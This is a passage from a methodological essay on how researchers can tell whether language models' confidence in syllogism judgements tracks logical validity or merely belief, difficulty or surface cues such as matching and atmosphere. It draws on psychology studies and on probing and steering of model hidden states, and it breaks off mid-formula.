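Suppose the set is balanced, the scale is suitable and a drop remains. The drop could still reflect either validity tracking or uncertainty about a hard item. The correct answer to the whale argument is "valid", but the model answers "invalid". Anything that raises the probability of "valid" moves the model toward the correct answer, but also toward 0.5 for each answer, as uncertainty would. The two explanations predict different results only when the probability of "valid" passes 0.5, but the model's answer then changes and the item is no longer part of the comparison.

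The simple formula shows that it can be impossible to tell whether a fall comes from validity tracking or item difficulty. The difficulty account in the table below gives validity no effect, makes belief slightly stronger, and subtracts 1.2 from the margin on every conflict item.

| | Tracking | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer bias | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Strength of belief | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Strength of validity | 0.6 | 0 |
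| Margin lost on conflict items | 0 | 1.2 |
| Robins | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Roses | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Whales | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mice | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The four margins are the same under both accounts. Testing more arguments of the same four kinds would measure the margins more precisely, but it could not show which account is correct. For that, a researcher has to measure something else.

This difficulty account may seem contrived, because the model's confidence has to fall on exactly the items where belief gives the wrong answer. If the model doesn't track validity, some other feature must distinguish those items. Invented words, a belief-only baseline and a comparison between logical forms can each help show whether such a feature is responsible.

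### Tests with invented words

The simplest extra measurement uses invented words in place of the real categories and keeps the logical form. The whale argument might become "All zimons blarg; feps are zimons; therefore feps blarg". Belief then favors neither answer. In the tracking example, the log-odds of "valid" should be 1.1 for valid forms and −0.1 for invalid ones, a difference of 1.2. In the difficulty example, the log-odds should be 0.5 for both forms.

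The difference in log-odds between valid and invalid forms is more useful than the size of the margins, because invented words might make a model less certain for reasons unrelated to logic, as the sentence task described earlier suggests. If they change the log-odds of both forms by the same amount, the difference stays the same.

A difference between valid and invalid forms with invented words shows that something about the forms affects the model's answers when there is no belief to follow. It doesn't show that the same thing happens when belief is strong. To test that, the researcher should compare the difference for each pair of forms with the drop for the same pair using real content. If the same effect of validity is responsible for both, they should be about the same size. For example, pairs with differences of 0.4 and 2.0 should have drops of about 0.4 and 2.0.

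Even a close match can't prove that the model is responding to validity rather than to some other property of the argument's form. Kosourikhina and Handley argue that in some invalid arguments the conflict is between two rules of thumb and doesn't involve logic. Using invented words doesn't remove the cues that such rules rely on.

### Comparing agreement with belief alone

No-conflict items can also help distinguish validity tracking from difficulty. If the model tracks validity, the logic of the robin argument should make it more confident than belief alone would. If conflict items are merely harder, the agreement between logic and belief should not raise its confidence.

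Testing this requires a baseline that reflects belief without validity. A researcher could show the model only the conclusion, with a note that the premises are missing, and ask whether the argument is valid. The average margin over believable and unbelievable conclusions would then be *b*, since the answer bias cancels. In the tracking example, the baseline is 2.0, the no-conflict items average 2.6 and the conflict items average 1.4. In the difficulty example, the baseline and the no-conflict average are both 2.6, and only the conflict items fall below the baseline.

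This baseline is less reliable than the one with invented words. Without premises, a model might rely more on belief, which would raise the baseline and make validity tracking look like item difficulty. It might also become less certain, which would lower the baseline and have the opposite effect. A researcher could leave out the premises in several ways and check whether the results agree. If they don't, this baseline can't distinguish tracking from difficulty.

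### Do easier forms produce larger drops?

If the model tracks validity, the fall should be largest on the logical forms it judges well, because validity affects its probabilities most on those, whereas a fall caused by difficulty should be largest on the forms it judges badly. Researchers should measure how well the model judges each form using arguments with invented words, because accuracy on conflict items also depends on the strength of belief.

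The easiest forms don't help. If *b* is 2.0 and *a* is 0.5, the model answers the whale argument correctly once *c* exceeds 1.5, so the argument drops out of the comparison. Conclusions that are obviously true or false would strengthen belief and keep more of the easier forms in.

Yang, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on people in *Belief bias, conflict detection, and logical complexity*. They classified syllogisms by the number of mental models they require, meaning the different situations someone has to picture to check the conclusion. For example, "All X are creatures; all dolphins are X; therefore all dolphins are creatures" requires one, while "No X are apples; some fruits are X; therefore some fruits are not apples" requires three. People were less confident and slower when they got conflict problems wrong than when they got no-conflict problems right, and these differences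 were no larger or smaller for three-model problems.

This seems to count against both predictions, but only weakly. The 39 people in the analysis took longer over three-model problems (18.9 seconds on average, compared with 13.8) but were not reliably less accurate on them, though a study of that size could miss a moderate difference in accuracy. The test needs forms that people judge less accurately, not just more slowly.

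The result also differs from those of Frey and De Neys, who found almost no drop in confidence on syllogisms, and Kosourikhina, who found that conflict did not affect confidence on them. *Conflict detection across various probabilistic reasoning tasks* found that fewer people detected conflict on more complex problems, as we would expect from validity tracking, but it tested reasoning about probability, not logic. None of this shows which pattern to expect in a language model.

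### Choosing between two arguments

A researcher can also remove the influence of belief by asking which of two arguments with the same conclusion is valid. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) introduced a task of this kind, in which people chose between two syllogisms shown together. Its first two experiments found no evidence of belief bias.

The two cigarette arguments from the first section would suit such a test, because they share a conclusion. The researcher would show them in both orders, since a model might favor whichever comes first. If validity affects the model's probabilities, it should favor the valid argument on average; otherwise it should favor neither, unless something else about the premises sways it. Like the test with invented words, this shows what a model can do when belief doesn't favor either answer, but a model might compare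 two arguments successfully and still ignore validity when it judges one alone.

The table brings together the predictions for a balanced set in which every answer follows belief.

| Measurement | Tracking | Difficulty | Answer bias alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop on all four kinds of argument | positive | positive | zero |
| Drop on valid arguments alone | positive, unless a lean toward "invalid" hides it | positive, unless a lean toward "invalid" hides it | positive with a lean toward "valid", negative with a lean toward "invalid" |
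| Log-odds of "valid" with invented words | higher for valid forms | same for valid and invalid forms | same for valid and invalid forms |
| No-conflict margins compared with belief alone | higher | same | same |
| Conflict margins compared with belief alone | lower | lower | same |
| Forms with the largest drop | those the model judges well | those the model judges badly | none |
| Choice between two arguments with the same conclusion | favors the valid one | no preference | no preference |

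In a real model, the drop may reflect both validity tracking and difficulty. If validity has strength *c* and conflict items lose a further *h* because they are hard, the drop is 2*c* + *h*. Suppose the drop is 1.2 with real content, and valid and invalid forms differ by 0.7 with invented words. Validity would then account for 0.7 of the drop (2*c*) and difficulty for the other 0.5 (*h*). This assumes that validity has the same effect in both cases. It accounts for less than 0.7 if real content distracts the model from the logic, and more if familiar words make the logic easier to follow.

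## Could other features of the argument stand in for validity?

Suppose a model passes the tests in the previous section. Its confidence drops on a balanced set, and with invented words it still gives "valid" a higher probability for valid forms than for invalid ones. Something about the form of the arguments must be affecting its answers, but the model may be responding to something simpler than validity. In many test sets, the valid arguments repeat words or negations in a pattern that the invalid ones lack. A model that had learned to favor this pattern would show the same drop without working out whether any conclusion follows. Psychologists have debated this possibility in people for over a decade, and much of what they have learned about choosing test items also applies to models.

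### Matching, atmosphere and pseudo-validity

One such pattern is matching, in which an argument's second premise and conclusion either both affirm or both deny the parts of the "if" sentence they mention.

| Argument | Valid? | Matching? |
|---|---|---|
| If it rained, the grass is wet. It rained. Therefore the grass is wet. | yes | yes |
| If it rained, the grass is wet. It rained. Therefore the grass is dry. | no | no |
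| If it rained, the grass is wet. The grass is wet. Therefore it rained. | no | yes |
| If it rained, the grass is wet. The grass is wet. Therefore it did not rain. | no | no |

The argument from wet grass to rain is invalid because a sprinkler could have wet the grass. Its form, affirming the consequent, is pseudo-valid, meaning that most people accept it anyway. The second premise and the conclusion match in that both affirm, and they also match in denying the antecedent ("It did not rain; therefore the grass is dry"), where both deny. In earlier studies with abstract content, which Kosourikhina and Handley review, people accepted about 60–70% of arguments that affirm the consequent and 40–60% of those that deny the antecedent.

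*Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens, 2025) argues that people use matching as a shortcut. Comparing only the first two arguments in the table can't test this, because someone who favors matching would give the same answers as someone who favors validity. Comparing the first argument with the third does test it, because both match but only one is valid.

Syllogisms with "all", "some" and "no" offer a similar shortcut, called atmosphere. *Are Logical Intuitions Only Make-Believe?*, by Meyer-Grant, Cruz and colleagues, quotes the classic description: people tend to accept a negative conclusion if either premise is negative, and a conclusion with "some" if either premise contains "some". Otherwise they tend to accept a conclusion with "all".

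Atmosphere often gives the right answer, but not always. The premises "No artists are bakers" and "All bakers are chemists" suggest the conclusion "No artists are chemists", which doesn't follow, because an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The premises do imply that some chemists are not artists, provided that there are any bakers. In the data that *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) analysed, people gave this valid conclusion only 3% of the time.

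### When confidence rises on conflict items

The arguments about roses and mice from the first section also affirm the consequent, with "all" in place of "if". Someone who thinks such arguments are valid will feel conflict on different items than the researcher expects. The roses argument counts as a conflict item because its believable conclusion doesn't follow, but someone who thinks it does follow will feel no conflict. The mice argument counts as a no-conflict item, but the same person will feel conflict because they think its unbelievable conclusion follows.

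Kosourikhina and Handley tested this idea in two experiments. In the first, 97 students judged 64 arguments with "if". Half were valid (modus ponens and modus tollens), and half were invalid (affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent). The students rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. In the second experiment, 151 students judged arguments with "all". The table shows confidence on conflict items minus confidence on no-conflict items, for answers that followed belief.

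| Arguments | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | −9.25 | −7.95 |
| Invalid | +9.77 | +6.29 |
| Average of the two | +0.26 | −0.83 |

When belief and validity conflicted, the students' confidence fell on valid arguments, as the conflict-detection method predicts, but rose by a similar amount on invalid ones. The average difference across both was less than one point out of 100. The students were more confident when they accepted a believable conclusion than when they rejected an unbelievable one, almost regardless of whether the argument was valid.

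Kosourikhina and Handley propose that the students sensed all the arguments to be valid. To check, they gave the students 20 more arguments with invented words and seven seconds for each. In the first experiment, the students accepted 73% of the valid arguments and 66% of the invalid ones, a difference just short of statistical significance. In the second, they accepted 63% and 62%. Students who accepted more of these abstract arguments also accepted more in the main task. If we relabel the invalid arguments as valid, which is how they seem to people, the rise in confidence becomes an ordinary drop of the same size. Kosourikhina and Handley conclude that the conflict in these invalid arguments is probably between two rules of thumb, with no logic involved.

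The confidence ratings alone don't establish that people are responding to a cue. A sense of validity that is equally strong for every argument would have the same effect as the answer bias in the previous section, which also produces differences of equal size and opposite sign. High acceptance of abstract arguments fits both explanations too. Arguments that break the matching pattern, such as the one from rain to dry grass, would distinguish the two, because people with a general lean toward "valid" should accept those as well. The two experiments included no such arguments, but Ghasemi and colleagues report that people consistently reject them, which favors the cue explanation.

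Validity also affected the students' answers more than it affected their confidence. In the second experiment, the students who saw only real words accepted 41% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and 19% of the invalid ones. Something correlated with validity therefore influenced their answers, even though it had no detectable effect on their confidence when they answered according to belief. We would expect this if people either notice that a conclusion follows and accept it, or don't notice and feel no doubt.

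At least one example item in that experiment is also questionable. Its premises are "All whales are mammals" and "Mammals can walk", its conclusion is "Whales can walk", and it counts as invalid. But if "mammals" means all mammals, the conclusion follows, and a student who sensed that it did was correct.

People might accept pseudo-valid arguments for reasons other than matching. They might take "if" to mean "if and only if", which would make both forms valid, so they would be reasoning correctly from a different premise. Or they might judge that wet grass makes rain likely, which is sensible but not deductive. Kosourikhina and Handley doubt that the "if and only if" reading is the main explanation, because people accept these arguments less often when they can easily think of a counterexample, like the sprinkler. The reversal also appeared with sentences such as "All plants need water",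 which hardly anyone would take to mean that only plants need water.

The result applies to invalid forms that people often accept, and doesn't show what happens to confidence when most people recognise an argument as invalid. It does mean that an experiment built from modus ponens and affirming the consequent, as many are, could find no average drop in confidence even among people who are quite sensitive to an argument's structure.

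### The dispute over logical intuition

These experiments are part of a longer dispute about whether people sense validity without trying to. In *Logic feels so good I like it*, Morsanyi and Handley (2012) had people rate how much they liked the conclusions of syllogisms. They gave higher ratings to conclusions that followed from the premises, although nobody had asked them to consider logic.

Klauer and Singmann objected that each conclusion had appeared only in valid arguments or only in invalid ones. "Some ice creams are not hot", for example, appeared only in an invalid argument. People might have liked the valid arguments' conclusions better as sentences, regardless of the premises. When Klauer and Singmann showed people the conclusions without the premises, the ratings followed the same pattern as with the full arguments.

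Singmann, Klauer and Kellen (2014), in *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, then ran the experiment in English, both with the original pairings and with conclusions assigned at random to valid and invalid arguments. The 22 people who saw the original pairings gave higher ratings to valid conclusions, but the effect disappeared among the 57 who saw the random pairings. These samples are small, but a joint analysis of three studies with random assignment also favored no effect.

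Trippas and colleagues defended logical intuition with another study, in which they balanced the content and still found that people liked valid conclusions more, across several kinds of argument. Meyer-Grant and colleagues pointed out that all the invalid conclusions in that study contradicted the premises, and that none fitted the matching or atmosphere pattern. In the first of five experiments, they had 52 people rate conclusions from 1 to 6, and added pseudo-valid arguments and versions of them with the conclusion reversed.

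| Comparison | What differs | Difference in liking |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and contradictory | validity and matching | 0.45 |
| Valid and pseudo-valid | validity | −0.03 |
| Pseudo-valid and its reversed version | matching | 0.65 |

The original effect replicated but vanished when both arguments matched. Meyer-Grant and colleagues also suspect that people who are asked a vague question about liking deliberately rate logic, since there would otherwise be little reason to show them the premises. Similarly, if a prompt contains a whole argument and asks whether its conclusion is believable, a model may treat the question as partly about the argument.

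Judgements of believability show much the same pattern as ratings of liking. *Logical intuition is not really about logic*, by Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues, found that pseudo-validity interfered with these judgements as much as validity did. The later study by Ghasemi and colleagues replicated this result with 202 students. Validity raised the share of conclusions they called believable by 48 percentage points, and pseudo-validity by 46.

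The students then took a short course on why the pseudo-valid forms are invalid. Afterwards, the effect of pseudo-validity on their judgements of logic fell from 81 points to 50, but its effect on their judgements of believability fell only from 46 to 37, which was not a reliable change. Ghasemi and colleagues argue that if a sense of logic had been interfering with judgements of belief, learning more logic should have reduced the interference from pseudo-valid arguments. This evidence is weaker than the near-equality of 48 and 46, because the students were right about just over half of the pseudo-valid test arguments at the end of the course, and the data are compatible with a fall of up to 23 points in the belief judgements.

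This criticism applies to some of the best evidence described earlier. Purcell and colleagues found signs of conflict even when people correctly judged believability, but in all their invalid arguments the conclusion contradicted the premises. Half of their arguments used "if", where contradiction and broken matching occur together. The other half used "or", and Meyer-Grant, Poggel and Klauer (2024), in *Surface Cues Explain the Logic-Liking Effect in Disjunctions*, attribute people's preference for valid conclusions in such arguments to surface cues as well.

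Defenders still have some evidence that matching does not explain everything. Nakamura and Kawaguchi report in *People Like Logical Truth* that logical principles affected how much people liked "if" statements, in addition to matching. Brisson and colleagues compared valid with invalid arguments at the same level of believability and found that both conflict and believability affected response times. Kosourikhina and Handley found no stable difference of this kind in their data.

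Another reply is to drop the claim that the competing response has to be logical. As Kosourikhina and Handley describe the account in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2022), any set of intuitions can compete and produce doubt. This keeps the idea that people detect conflict, but lower confidence then shows only that two intuitions disagreed. A drop in a model's confidence would likewise give no specific information about validity.

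### False premises

However well the forms are chosen, a problem remains, because a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. In the whale argument, that premise is "All mammals walk". The other three kinds of argument don't need a false premise, and the premises about robins, roses and mice are all true.

Suppose a false premise makes a model less certain of any answer, while validity has no effect and there is no answer bias. Belief gives every answer a margin of 2.0, and a false premise lowers the margin by 0.8. The whale argument, the only one of the four with a false premise, then has a margin of 1.2, and the other three stay at 2.0. The conflict items average 1.6 and the no-conflict items 2.0. Even though the set is perfectly balanced, the false premise produces a drop of 0.4 that looks like an effect of conflict.

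Looking at valid and invalid arguments separately helps but is not conclusive. The drop is 0.8 on valid arguments and zero on invalid ones. A model with a slight bias toward "valid" and a weak effect of validity, each with a strength of 0.2, would produce the same two figures.

False premises could also hide a real drop. Some models may confuse validity with truth and call an argument "invalid" because a premise is false. Since "invalid" is the belief-following answer to the whale argument, this confusion would raise that answer's margin and make the drop look smaller.

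One solution is to replace the term that the premises share with an invented word, as Kosourikhina and Handley did for about half of the students in their second experiment. "All hirks can walk; whales are hirks; whales can walk" has an unbelievable conclusion, but neither premise sounds false. At least one must be false, because whales can't walk. But a model could infer this only by detecting that the conclusion follows from the premises, so any doubt about the premises that arose this way would depend on validity.

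False premises may matter. Students' confidence in their belief-following errors was 4.35 points below their own usual confidence on no-conflict items of the same form when the arguments used real words, and 1.06 points below it when they used invented words. These figures are larger than the averages in the earlier table, partly because the calculation left out no-conflict answers given with very low confidence, which raises the baseline. The difference between the two groups was statistically reliable. It could come from the false premises, but invented words might also change how people process the argument.

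Another solution is to keep real words and put a false premise in every argument. In each argument below, the first premise is false and the second is true.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All animals have feathers; robins are animals; therefore robins have feathers. | All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers have thorns; roses have thorns; therefore roses are flowers. | All insects have fur; mice have fur; therefore mice are insects. |

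The first experiment by Kosourikhina and Handley used a similar method for its valid arguments. One of the examples with a believable conclusion begins "If a bird is black, then it's a raven", which is also false. False premises are therefore a less likely explanation of the 9.25-point drop on valid arguments in that experiment. Some false premises are still more implausible than others, since "All animals have feathers" is more absurd than "All mammals walk". A researcher could ask the model separately how likely each premise is to be true, and choose arguments whose premises are about equally implausible.

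### What is known about language models and these cues

Language models do seem to use atmosphere, at least when they have to choose a conclusion. Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, gave models two premises and nine options, including "Nothing follows". The models wrote out some reasoning before they answered. LLaMA-3 8B, a small open model, chose a correct conclusion for 71% of the premise pairs that had a correct and believable one. When nothing followed, it was right less than 1% of the time.

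Atmosphere predicted 92% of LLaMA's correct conclusions. It also predicted 83% of the model's mistakes on premise pairs from which nothing followed, and 63% of its mistakes on the other pairs. A random choice among the eight conclusions would fit atmosphere about a quarter of the time, because atmosphere fixes the quantifier of the conclusion but not the order of its terms. When nothing followed, the mistakes of Pythia-1.4B, a much weaker model, fitted atmosphere 24% of the time. LLaMA's correct answers are therefore poor evidence that it was tracking validity, since the same shortcut accounts for most of its right and wrong answers.

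Training can remove this shortcut. After Bertolazzi and colleagues trained LLaMA-3 8B on syllogisms made of invented words, it answered 96% of the test problems correctly, and atmosphere predicted none of its remaining mistakes on pairs of premises from which nothing followed. But on a set of arguments with invented words, its accuracy fell from 99% with two premises to 85% with four, although the longer arguments required the same kinds of inference. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore don't rule out that it had learned a more elaborate form of pattern matching.

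The order of the terms is another cue. When the premises run from artists to bakers and then from bakers to chemists, people prefer conclusions that run from artists to chemists. Eisape and colleagues found the same preference in all four sizes of PaLM 2, a family of Google models, and it was moderately stronger than in people. The terms in their study, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, had no obvious connection, so belief can't explain the preference.

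Eisape and colleagues also sampled each model repeatedly and found that its answers usually varied more on syllogisms it got wrong. But on the three syllogisms where people most consistently give the same wrong answer, including the one about artists and bakers, the PaLM 2 models also tended to settle on a wrong answer. A model can therefore be confidently wrong about a hard argument if a misleading cue is strong enough, and a conflict item with such a form might show no drop.

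Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, which picked a conclusion after reasoning in writing. Neither measured the probabilities of "valid" and "invalid" for a finished argument. The studies show that models can pick up cues of this kind, but not how much the cues contribute to an immediate judgement.

### Choosing items that separate a cue from validity

Adding a term for matching to the formula shows how the choice of arguments affects the result. Let a match add *m* to the log-odds of "valid" and a mismatch subtract *m*, and let *c* be the strength of validity, as before. The table gives the confidence drop when every answer follows belief. In the last row, the pseudo-valid arguments replace the valid ones.

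| Arguments compared | Drop | Only matching matters (*m* = 0.6) | Only validity matters (*c* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens and its reversed version | 2*c* + 2*m* | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Modus ponens and affirming the consequent | 2*c* | 0 | 1.2 |
| Affirming the consequent and its reversed version | 2*m* | 1.2 | 0 |

A researcher who used only modus ponens and its reversed version would find a drop of 1.2 in both models and might conclude that both track validity. Adding arguments that affirm the consequent distinguishes the two models. To keep "if" from being read as "if and only if", the premise could say that the grass is wet if it rained but may be wet for other reasons. The fourth combination, a valid argument that doesn't match, is missing because Meyer-Grant and colleagues know of no way to build one with "if", so they can't check whether validity has the same effect without matching.

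Syllogisms allow tighter control. Singmann and colleagues use a pair like this one:

- No hot things are vons, and some vons are ice creams, so some ice creams are not hot. (valid)
- No ice creams are vons, and some vons are hot, so some ice creams are not hot. (invalid)

Both arguments have the same conclusion, so its believability and appeal are the same. Both also have a "no" premise followed by a "some" premise, so atmosphere favors the conclusion equally. The invented word keeps the premises from sounding false. If a model gives "valid" a higher probability for the first argument than for the second, none of these features can explain the difference.

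The order of the terms does differ. The premises of the invalid argument run from ice creams to vons to hot things, in the same direction as the conclusion, while those of the valid argument run the other way. If a model has the preference that Eisape and colleagues found, term order favors the invalid argument and could hide an effect of validity. But "No hot things are vons" means the same as "No vons are hot", and "Some vons are ice creams" means the same as "Some ice creams are vons", so a researcher can write each argument with its terms in every order and average the results.

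The remaining difference is that the "no" premise mentions hot things in the valid argument and ice creams in the invalid one. A model could have learned to accept a conclusion whenever the "no" premise mentions the conclusion's second term. That rule gives the right answer for this pair whatever order the terms are in, so only an argument of a different form can expose it. For example, "No hot things are vons; some vons are not ice creams; therefore some ice creams are not hot" satisfies the rule and fits the atmosphere pattern, but it is invalid.

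A researcher can keep adding forms on which the simplest remaining rule fails. Validity in these arguments depends on form, so a model that judges it correctly must use features of the form. The more forms a single rule handles correctly, the less it matters whether we call it a cue or a method of working out validity. Many shortcuts could produce a drop on one pair of forms, but if the drop persists across forms chosen so that those shortcuts fail, it is good evidence that the model's probabilities track validity on arguments of that kind.

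## What do measurements inside the model add?

With an open model, researchers can also examine the steps that lead to an answer's probability. For each token in an argument, every layer of the model produces a list of thousands of numbers called a hidden state. The model computes the probabilities of "valid" and "invalid" from the last layer's hidden state at the answer position, so anything that shifts the probabilities must first change that hidden state. Hidden states could therefore help researchers distinguish between explanations that predict the same margins.

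### Directions for "valid" and "plausible"

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the source of the content effect in the hidden states of ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Their 1,280 syllogisms cover all 64 combinations of premises, using ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. The models judged whether each syllogism was valid and, in a separate task, whether statements such as "All evergreens are pines" were true.

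They found a direction for "valid" by taking the average hidden state just before the model answered "valid" and subtracting the average just before it answered "invalid". This direction points from a typical "invalid" state to a typical "valid" one. They used the same method with "true" and "false" to find a direction for "plausible", their word for believable.

They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In their two main models, the similarity between "valid" and "plausible" averaged 0.53 to 0.64, although one passage gives the lower figure as 0.48. As a control, the models judged which of two terms was the broader category, using the same vocabulary. The similarity between the direction for this task and "valid" was 0.10 to 0.13, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the overlap. But answering "valid" or "true"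 endorses what the prompt presents, so part of the overlap may be a general tendency to endorse things. Having the model answer with arbitrary letters, and swapping their meanings half the time, would help rule this out.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then tested whether the directions affect answers by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's hidden state as it runs. They always steered away from the model's original answer. In nine of the ten models, the "plausible" direction could flip most judgements of validity and the "valid" direction could flip most judgements of truth, at least in some late layers. They counted flipped answers and did not measure probabilities. They also steered by a large amount, the full distance between two averages, so the experiment doesn't show how far belief normally moves an answer.

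Models with more similar directions also tended to have larger content effects. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was about 0.056 higher for each 0.1 increase in similarity (*p* = 0.017). But step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the content effect without reliably changing the similarity, so similarity can't fully explain the effect.

### How a shared direction could lower the margin

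A model's score for each token is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state. The log-odds of "valid" are the score for "valid" minus the score for "invalid", so they are also a weighted sum of those numbers. If believability and validity each add something to the hidden state, their effects on the log-odds also add, apart from a rescaling step that most models apply first. The additive formula used earlier could arise this way.

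The overlap between the "valid" and "plausible" directions explains why believability would affect the log-odds. Suppose the log-odds measure how far the hidden state lies along the "valid" direction, and the "plausible" direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with it. A push of 4 along "plausible" then moves the state 2 along "valid", which raises the log-odds. If the directions were at right angles, the same push would leave the log-odds unchanged.

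The unbelievable conclusions of the whale and mouse arguments push the state by −4 along "plausible", which lowers the log-odds by 2.0. With the same answer bias (0.5) and strength of validity (0.6) as in the earlier example, the margins are again 0.9 for whales and 2.1 for mice. The model is less confident about whales, although no part of it compares belief with validity to detect a conflict. The drop would still count as validity tracking, because validity caused it.

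One of Bertolazzi and colleagues' own experiments suggests that real models are more complicated than the additive formula. They averaged the hidden states for all the validity questions and for all the truth questions, then added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages to one layer of Qwen2.5-32B. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, while accuracy barely changed (81.6% to 82.2%). They added the same vector for every argument, which in the additive formula could change only the answer bias. A change in bias large enough to remove most of the content effect would normally have lowered accuracy, so the later layers must have done more than add the vector to their other inputs. The model still got about 18% of the arguments wrong. Either it had no reliable judgement of validity for belief to override, or the added vector damaged that judgement.

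A model's hidden state might also contain a separate signal for conflict itself. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, looked for such a signal when passages in a prompt contradict one another. They trained linear probes, classifiers that take a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, to tell contradictory prompts from consistent ones. For most kinds of contradiction, the probes scored above 0.85 (0.5 is chance) in the middle and later layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They did not link this signal to answer probabilities, and the probes may have relied on differences in wording between the contradictory and consistent versions.

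The same test would be more informative with a balanced set of syllogisms, because a linear probe couldn't then detect conflict from belief and validity alone. If each argument gets +1 or −1 for believability and the same for validity, the total is 2 for robins, −2 for mice and 0 for the two conflict items, roses and whales. The no-conflict items lie on both sides of the conflict items, so ranking arguments by this total separates the two groups no better than chance. Weighting the two scores differently doesn't help. A probe that scored well would therefore suggest that the model represents conflict separately, provided that nothing else, such as the false premise in the whale argument, distinguishes the conflict items.

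### Why the model's own answers are not enough

Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted the hidden states by the model's answer, not by whether the argument was valid, because they wanted to know what the model treats as valid. The "valid" direction therefore shows what pushes the model toward saying "valid", which need not be the argument's validity.

In a model that always follows belief, subtracting the averages gives the difference between believable and unbelievable conclusions. The "valid" direction would then probably be very similar to the "plausible" one, and each might steer the model's answers on the other's task, even if the model were completely insensitive to validity.

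Real models are less extreme, but the same problem affects them to some degree. The accuracy figures for Qwen2.5-32B imply that it called 169 of the 384 test arguments "valid", including 41 that were invalid. Of those 169 arguments, 67% had believable conclusions, compared with 38% of the arguments it called "invalid". If the proportions were similar among the arguments used to build the directions, the "valid" direction would partly reflect believability because of how it was built. This effect is stronger the more a model follows belief, which may explain some of the link between similarity and the content effect. Sorting the same test arguments by true validity would almost remove the imbalance, since 46% of the valid ones and 54% of the invalid ones had believable conclusions.

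### What a direction for true validity would add

Researchers could test whether the hidden state carries information about validity, even when the answer follows belief, by fitting a direction in it that separates valid from invalid arguments. They have to include correct answers as well as belief-following errors, and compare valid and invalid arguments that received the same answer. In the errors alone, the model calls every valid argument "invalid" and every invalid one "valid", so a direction that registered only the coming answer would perfectly separate the valid arguments from the invalid ones.

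For example, the researcher could fit a direction that separates valid from invalid arguments among those with believable conclusions that the model accepts, such as the arguments about robins and roses. The model answers "valid" to all of them, so the answer can't explain the separation. Difficulty could explain it, because the roses argument is also the one in which belief and validity conflict. To test this, the researcher would apply the same direction to arguments with unbelievable conclusions that the model rejects.

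| Argument | Model's answer | If the direction registers validity | If it registers difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robins (valid, believable) | valid | valid side | easy side |
| Roses (invalid, believable) | valid | invalid side | hard side |
| Whales (valid, unbelievable) | invalid | valid side | hard side |
| Mice (invalid, unbelievable) | invalid | invalid side | easy side |

A direction for validity groups whales with robins, while a direction for difficulty groups whales with roses. Margins alone can't make this distinction. The researcher would need to use a layer where the answer has not yet formed, or remove the part of the hidden state that sets the log-odds. Otherwise the direction might just reproduce the log-odds of "valid", which are higher for robins than for roses and higher for whales than for mice under both explanations.

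Even a direction that passed this test might have no effect on the answer. To find out, the researcher would have to remove the direction from the hidden state and measure the margins again. If the confidence drop shrank, and removing other directions of similar size did not shrink it, the information about validity was probably causing the drop. If the drop stayed the same, the model had the information but its answers did not depend on it.

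Two recent studies use true validity, though neither runs this test. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear probes recover validity best from hidden states about three-quarters of the way through a model. It then introduces a method that finds the training arguments whose hidden states are closest to a new argument's, takes a majority vote of their true labels, and steers the model toward that answer. With this method, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6%.

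The gain means the method corrected at least two-thirds of the model's original mistakes. Steering in one fixed direction had not helped this model, because it raised accuracy on valid arguments while lowering it on invalid ones, or the reverse. So for most of the mistakes, the hidden state probably contained enough information to recover the right answer. But the method didn't change Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy, and the overall figures don't show how many of the corrected mistakes had followed belief.

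The information may also have been about the arguments' form rather than their validity. The training and test arguments came from the same collection of logical schemes, so the method could match a test argument to training arguments of the same form and copy their labels. This would work even if the model represented only an argument's form and not whether it was valid.

The same doubt applies to *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), in which Maraia, Valentino and colleagues trained small networks to convert a model's hidden state for an argument with real content into one resembling its hidden state for an argument about letters ("All X need Y"). They then steered six models toward the converted states. They scored each model by multiplying its accuracy by 1 minus the accuracy gap between conflict and no-conflict items. The average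 score in English rose from 58.1 to 97.0. The average score in six other widely used languages also rose, from 47.8 to 85.6, although the networks were trained only on English, so the information the networks used was not tied to English wording.

If the networks had only stripped away the content, the steered models should have done about as well as they did on arguments about letters. Instead, their accuracy was between 4% and 17% higher. Maraia and colleagues attribute this to a reduction in noise. But the networks may instead have learned to judge validity themselves, since their training targets were letter arguments that the model had judged correctly and whose true validity matched that of the input argument. In that case, the steered model's success would be weak evidence on whether validity affects the unsteered model's probabilities.

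### Internal disagreement and uncertain answers

A study of ethical judgements comes closer to linking internal conflict with uncertainty. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained one probe on scenarios about duties and another on scenarios about consequences. They then gave each new scenario a conflict score:

conflict = |*p*₁ − *p*₂| × the smaller of *c*₁ and *c*₂

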